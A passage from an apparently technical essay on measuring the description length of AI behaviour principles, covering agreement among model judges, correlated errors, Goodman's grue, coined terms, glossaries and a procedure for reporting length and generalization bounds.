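Writing the missing ranking into the text would take about 65 bits for 21 principles. But a strict ranking wouldn't reproduce people's choices exactly, because no principle was chosen in all of its conflicts.

Even where the consensus of the principles favored one answer, people chose the other in 28.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles came from a separate project, so the annotators weren't trying to follow them and may have had good reasons that aren't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer some principles favored.

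GPT-4o's choices went against the consensus in less than 1% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because the consensus consisted of GPT-4o's own readings of the principles. The low rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o read them well.

Writing more principles may not remove discretion. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that even a clearly stated principle can leave open which facts matter, how broadly it applies and how much weight it has. A rule that settled these questions would also need interpreting.

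A test with a much longer text supports this. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec, a detailed public document on how the company's models should behave, and had them judge whether each of 5,000 replies complied with it. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the replies, about 72% on average.

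Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. On average, the models flagged 40% of the replies as problematic. Readers who each flagged 40% at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of the replies. Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (72 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged the reply compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Ordinary English allows both readings of "factual". Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so the models would probably agree more often on everyday requests.

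### Agreement among similar readers

Low disagreement is harder to interpret than high disagreement, because readers can share a mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models that judge pairs of answers make the same errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much independent evidence as

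n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten judges based on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

More capable models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test.

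Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, though a majority vote of the three strongest models was still more accurate.

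These studies could detect shared errors because their questions had accepted answers. A team that uses five models to judge whether a reply is respectful may have no accepted answer to check them against. If all five classify the reply as respectful, they may be right, or they may have learned the same questionable idea of respect from similar text.

Agreement is also weak evidence of how complicated a concept is. Suppose a team runs five identical copies of a model with exactly repeatable output and gives them the rule "Do not be fnord". All five will give the same verdict on every case, so the entropy is 0, although a reader learns almost nothing from the text. Whatever determines the verdicts is in the model. People who grew up in the same culture are much less alike than the five copies, but they too can agree about "cruel" because they have learned the same complicated things.

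Readers can disagree about even a simple rule. Given "Keep replies short", they might split evenly on whether a 150-word reply complies. A word limit would settle the question, and specifying one of 1,024 possible limits takes only 10 bits.

Rule 31 in He and colleagues' collection requires a reply to be "ethical and moral" and to avoid "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm". Its entropy across Qwen2.5-32B's readings never exceeded 0.041, among the lowest of the 56 rules. This is weak evidence that ethics is simple, because most WildChat replies probably raise no ethical doubts and all twelve readings relied on the same model's understanding of "harm".

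## When shared meaning may go uncounted, and how to report length

A principle yields no verdicts until an interpreter reads it, so the full length of a decision rule has two parts:

L(decision rule) = L(text) + L(interpreter)

The interpreter corresponds to the translator in the invariance theorem, which *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) calls an emulator. For principle sets, the interpreter is much longer than the text. Set A's text takes 36 bits, assuming 3 bits per token, while the parameters of a model such as Chinchilla take about 1.1 trillion bits.

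### Leaving out the interpreter

If a team compares two principle sets under the same interpreter, the second term is the same for both and cancels. At 3 bits per token, Set B takes 45 bits, so it is 9 bits longer than Set A whether or not the team counts the model.

A length guarantee gives a stronger reason to leave the interpreter out, because the length only has to include choices that the verdicts could have influenced. If the team fixed the interpreter beforehand, it adds nothing to the length, and the guarantee holds however complicated the model's concept of harm is. Adding 1.1 trillion bits for the interpreter to Set A's length would raise the set's margin with 500 cases from 0.17 to about 28,000, and any margin above 1 is already useless.

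The case is different for anything that learns from the verdicts. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images using only 20 labelled images per class. One method searched for good prompts, and the other trained a *linear probe*, a small classifier that takes CLIP's numerical description of an image as its input. The probe had a test error of 3.8%, compared with 13.8% for the prompts. But the guaranteed upper limit on error was 63% for the prompts and 259% for the probe, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. The calculation had to count the probe's adjustable numbers because they came from the labels, but it left out CLIP's own parameters for both methods.

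The probe was the better classifier even though its guarantee was useless. A team that fine-tunes its interpreter on the collected verdicts may also get better results, but it will have to show this on new cases, because the length of its principles no longer limits the error.

### English as a code

The guarantee holds for any code the team fixes in advance, but a good code gives short descriptions to rules that work. In *Occam's razor*, Yudkowsky treats the length of an English sentence as a poor measure of complexity, because "witch" and "angry" are short words for complicated things. There are two good replies to this objection.

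One objection to Yudkowsky's comparison is that any account of the Norse world already had to describe people, including minds that get angry. Once it described one such mind, adding another took few bits. Most of the bits needed to add the thunder god went to his power to throw lightning, which nobody had observed in a person. On this view, the comparison overstates the length the god added, because it counts the full description of a mind that the account already contained.

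The other reply is that common things get short names, so a short English sentence tends to describe something that has mattered before. A Norse farmer who judged everyday explanations by the length of the computer program needed to express them would have done badly, because people and animals take long programs to describe, yet they caused many of the events on a farm. The thunder god failed as an explanation because of what people later learned about lightning, which had little to do with the number of words.

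For principles about conduct, the second reply seems strong. People have argued for centuries about cruelty, fairness and consent, and a code that keeps these words short favors distinctions that many of them found useful. A programming language has no such bias. However, English also has short ways to express old prejudices, and it may lack a word for a problem that only AI systems raise.

Centuries of other people's cases can shape the code without weakening the guarantee, because the only evidence that matters for the guarantee is the collected verdicts. Using a person's mind as a starting point therefore need not count the same evidence twice, even though that mind is the result of learning.

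Endress reaches a related conclusion from psychology, arguing that a realistic measure of complexity should use the *primitives* of actual human learners, the built-in operations that determine what they find easy. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetric more easily than they notice that it consists of two identical shapes side by side, although making the symmetric figure requires the extra step of reflecting the copy. Endress's argument supports measuring principles in terms their readers know, but Endress also doubts that short descriptions explain what people learn, and nobody has a complete list of human primitives.

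A general code like English doesn't have to be ideal. Yang and colleagues consider a specialised code and a general one that makes every rule at most C times as long. The length term in the guarantee then grows by at most a factor of C. If C is 2, a 60-bit principle takes up to 120 bits in the general code, and its margin with 500 cases rises from 0.21 to at most 0.29. But the two codes may still lead to different rules, which can agree on all the collected cases and disagree on others.

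### Where the exemption stops

If a provider replaces the model, the text stays 36 bits long, but the old observed error no longer applies. The team can run its 500 cases again with the new model and add the same margin to the new observed error, as long as the new model hasn't learned from the verdicts and the team didn't choose it for its results on those cases.

New cases may also come from a different population. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the intended rule accepts a block of zeros followed by equally many ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so "accept 01 and 0011" is always right for strings of that length. Under some codes this list is shorter than the general rule, but it wrongly rejects 000111. In their experiments with nested problems, when the working was 25–50% longer than the training limit, the model that could read all of its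 working was 24.5% accurate, while the model restricted to reading part of it was 99.3% accurate.

Yang and colleagues also studied tasks where the right answer depends on only one part of the input. They proved that if a rule that reads the whole input fits the training cases and is shorter than the shortest fitting rule that reads only the relevant part, it must get at least one training case wrong when given only the relevant part. For example, a company's weapons reviewers might have submitted all the unacceptable requests. If the interpreter can see who submitted each request, "Refuse whatever the weapons reviewers submitted" will fit every verdict, but it will be useless once the requests come from customers. Hiding the submitter's name from the interpreter removes this shortcut.

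The exemption also doesn't support a claim that one principle is inherently simpler than another. In Endress's example, one programming language can add and multiply, and another can only add. A program that multiplies is as long as a program that adds in the first language, but longer in the second, because the programmer has to build multiplication out of addition. "Harm" is a built-in operation for most readers of English, but a reader without the concept would have to build it. A team can therefore report that Set A is shorter than Set B under a named code and for a named interpreter, but not that respect is a simpler idea than weapons.

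### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the invented word "grue" to show how much depends on vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, an object is grue if it is green and is examined before some future time t, or if it is blue and is not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the same observations and have four words each, but they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after t.

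The form of the definitions can't show whether "green" and "blue" or "grue" and "bleen" are the basic pair. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time t. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours, and somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen".

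Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" takes priority. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, objects that nobody has explained how to count past uses, or when two uses express the same hypothesis. Entrenchment could also favor an old theory with many patches over a simple new one. Elliott Sober points out that the use of a made-up word matters to the puzzle only if you think that use bears on what we ought to believe.

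A length guarantee doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle. It covers new cases from the same source as the old ones, and if all the cases, old and new, date from before t, the green and grue hypotheses agree on every one. The guarantee would hold even if a team fixed in advance a code in which "grue" is short. The more practical danger is that somebody coins a word after seeing the verdicts.

Suppose a team decides 500 verdicts by coin toss, and 250 come out "not acceptable". The team invents the word "glarm" for the replies in those 250 cases and writes the rule "Do not give glarm replies." At 3 bits per token, the rule takes 18 bits. Because the rule has no observed errors, the formula for such rules would put its true error at no more than 3%, but no rule can have a true error below 50% on new coin tosses.

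The calculation goes wrong because an interpreter fixed before the verdicts has no definition of "glarm". The team has to specify which 250 cases the word covers, and there are about 2^495 possibilities. If the team adds the list to the rule's text, the rule takes 513 bits and the limit becomes 72%, which is true but useless. If the team instead trains the interpreter to recognise glarm replies, the interpreter depends on the verdicts and the guarantee no longer applies.

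A coined word can also hide an ordinary exception. Scorzato's example is the satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters accept that people rarely lie, except for those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. If they define "Ξ-people" as everyone else, they can write that Ξ-people rarely lie, which moves the exception from the sentence into the definition.

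Set B allows the same trick. If we define an "arms request" as a request for instructions for making weapons that is not about history, Set B becomes "Do not answer arms requests," which has five words and no exceptions instead of thirteen words and one exception. At the extreme, Scorzato notes, a physicist can let one symbol stand for a whole theory and write every law as Ξ = 0. A company can similarly replace all its rules with "Follow the policy."

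Scorzato thinks measurement can stop this. A single direct measurement gives one connected range of values, such as 20 ± 1 degrees. Someone with a slightly inaccurate clock who examines a green emerald very close to time t can't tell whether it is grue or bleen, so the range splits in two. Defining "grue" therefore takes an additional step, because it needs a clock as well as a measurement of colour. Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory as its shortest length among all formulations that preserve both its logic and the precision of its measurements.

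This is a serious attempt at a measure that doesn't depend on language, but it is hard to apply to principles because no instrument measures disrespect. It is still useful because it suggests checking whether reviewers can apply a coined word to a new request using only what they normally see. They couldn't apply "glarm" without looking up each request in the list, but they could apply "arms request", which is an ordinary abbreviation and only needs to be counted honestly.

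### Paying once for a definition

The remedy is to count each new definition toward the length of the principle set. Linguists have done the same with grammars. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* includes the lexicon in the length of a grammar, so material moved from the rules into the lexicon still counts.

Endress uses the string "Thedogbitesthedog" to show how to count length. The total length is the number of words in the lexicon, plus the letters needed to spell them, plus the number of words needed to write out the string. If every letter is a separate word, the total is 9 + 9 + 17 = 35. If the whole string is one word, it is 1 + 17 + 1 = 19. With the two words "thedog" and "bites", it is 2 + 11 + 3 = 16, because "thedog" appears twice in the string but is spelled only once in the lexicon. For the shorter string "Thedogbites", which uses each word once, the single-word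 lexicon would give the shorter total, 13 instead of 15.

A glossary works in the same way. Suppose a definition has length d, the defined term has length n each time it appears, and writing out its meaning instead would have length e. With k uses, the glossary makes the text shorter if

d + kn < ke, or k > d / (e − n)

The long version of the rule against harm replaced the two-word phrase "harm others" with a 41-word phrase. A glossary entry for the term takes 46 words.

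| Uses of "harm others" | Words if written out each time | Words with a glossary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 48 |
| 2 | 82 | 50 |
| 5 | 205 | 56 |

With ten uses, each one takes an average of 6.6 words, including its share of the definition. A word that a team coins to handle one awkward case doesn't get enough use to spread out its definition this way, so counting definitions toward length discourages such words without discouraging useful ones. The saving is smaller when length is measured with gzip or a language model, since both encode the second copy of a long phrase in few bits.

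A glossary that the team fixed before seeing the verdicts is part of the interpreter and does not count toward the guarantee, but any definition added afterwards counts in full. So does a new meaning for an old word. For example, a late note that "weapon" includes drones can fit the verdicts as closely as a coined term, and readers are less likely to notice it.

### Sets A and B with their words defined

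The following comparison is a constructed example. The definitions are only illustrations, and other authors would write different ones. Set A gets the 46-word entry for "harm others", which ends with an "unless" clause about consent, and a 23-word entry for "respect" based on Darwall's recognition respect. Set B gets two new definitions:

- "A weapon is an object or substance made mainly to injure or kill."
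- "A user asks about history if they want to know how people made or used something before 1900."

In the table, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, and a clause counts as an exception if it begins with "unless". The table lists definitions separately from rules.

| Version | Words | Rules | Exceptions | Definitions | Bits, uniform over 50,000 tokens | Bits, assumed 3 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
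| Set A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 187 | 36 |
| Set B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 234 | 45 |
| Set A with definitions | 79 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,389 | 267 |
| Set B with definitions | 44 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 749 | 144 |

As written, Set A is shorter in words and bits and has fewer exceptions, while Set B has fewer rules. If the team defines only Set A's terms, Set A becomes about six times as long as Set B. If it defines both sets' terms, Set A is still longer, at 79 words to Set B's 44.

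Set A becomes the shorter set again if the company's policy already defines "harm others" for use in other rules. Set A then needs a definition only for "respect", which brings it to 33 words, fewer than Set B with definitions. Correcting Set B's definitions would probably also make it longer, because the one for "weapon" covers rat poison and the one for history leaves out the First World War.

None of these totals is the true length. With 500 cases and 3 bits per token, Set A has a margin of 0.17 if the interpreter already understood its terms or if the glossary came before the verdicts. If the team wrote the glossary after studying the verdicts, the margin is 0.43, even though the principle set would be identical and every verdict might be too.

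### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the team wants to know.

| Purpose | Measure | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting overfitting | Bits under a code fixed before the verdicts | The rules, and any definitions written or changed afterwards |
| Estimating prompt cost | Tokens under the current model's tokenizer | Everything the model reads, including old definitions |
| Helping people read the rules | Words and unfamiliar terms, with a test of understanding | Whatever these readers have to learn |
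| Auditing | Rules, exceptions, priorities and definitions, counted separately | Every document the rules refer to, with the date of each change |

The same glossary can therefore count for one purpose and not for another. The two definitions for Set A add 69 words to every prompt that includes them, no matter when the team wrote them. They add nothing to the overfitting measure if the team wrote them before it collected any cases. They may only hinder a person who already understands "harm".

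Word counts are a rough guide to how easily people can read a text. Endress describes experiments in which infants couldn't keep track of four identical objects until they heard two of them called by one invented name and two by another. Names seem to help people group information, so a good term can make a policy easier to remember even if its definition adds words.

Reasons may help in the same way. In a study by Pacer and Lombrozo that Endress discusses, people were asked to explain a patient's weight loss and fatigue. They preferred an explanation in which depression caused both poor appetite and insomnia, which in turn caused the symptoms, to one with just poor appetite and insomnia. The preferred explanation had three causes instead of two, but only one was unexplained. Endress suggests that a common cause makes the facts easier to remember. Readers of a policy might similarly find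 five rules with a shared reason easier than four unrelated ones, although the experiment wasn't about policies. The simplest test is to give people both versions and some new cases.

An auditor, by contrast, needs separate counts of parts such as exceptions and definitions, because a single total can hide a lot. An auditor who counts "Follow the policy" as one rule will miss everything in the policy. Separate counts also show when somebody moves an exception into a definition, because the number of exceptions falls while the number of definitions rises.

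### A reporting procedure

A team that wants to report the length of its principles can follow these steps. The first three come before it sees any verdicts.

1. Choose the main code and record its details. For a language model, these include the exact version, the temperature and any preceding text. For a token count, they include the tokenizer.
2. Fix the interpreter, which covers the model version, the surrounding instructions, what the model can see of each case, and how its replies become verdicts. Save the glossary with it.
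3. Write down the counting rules. They should settle whether items in a list are separate rules, which clauses are exceptions, and how to count priorities and definitions.
4. After writing the principles, list every definition that is new or has changed since step 2, and add its length to the text.
5. Report the length under the main code and under at least two others, for example a uniform code and a second language model. If the team quotes only the best result, it has to add the bits for choosing among the codes.
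6. Test the finished set once on new cases drawn from the requests the system will actually receive.
7. Run the same new cases with a second interpreter, preferably from a different developer, and report how often the two disagree.

If one of two sets is shorter under every code in step 5, the team can call it shorter with some confidence. If the order changes between codes, the team should report the change instead of calling either set shorter.

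Suppose a team follows the procedure with Set A and adds no definitions. Set A gives 20 wrong verdicts on the 500 collected cases, an observed error of 4%. With δ = 0.05, the length guarantee limits the true error to 21% under the main code, at 36 bits, and to 40% under the uniform code, at 187 bits. On 200 new cases, the first interpreter is wrong 12 times and the second 22 times. If the team divides δ equally between the two tests, each margin is 0.096, so the limits on true error are about 16% for the first interpreter and 21% for the second.

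The new cases give a lower limit for the first interpreter than the length guarantee does, and they give the only limit for the second. The team can now define "respect" to help the second interpreter, but the definition then counts toward the length, and a fair test of the revised set needs another batch of cases.

The error counts don't show how differently the two interpreters read Set A. With yes-or-no verdicts, they disagree exactly where one is wrong and the other is right. With 12 and 22 errors, they could disagree as few as 10 times, if the second interpreter repeats all of the first one's mistakes, or as many as 34 times, if they have no mistakes in common.
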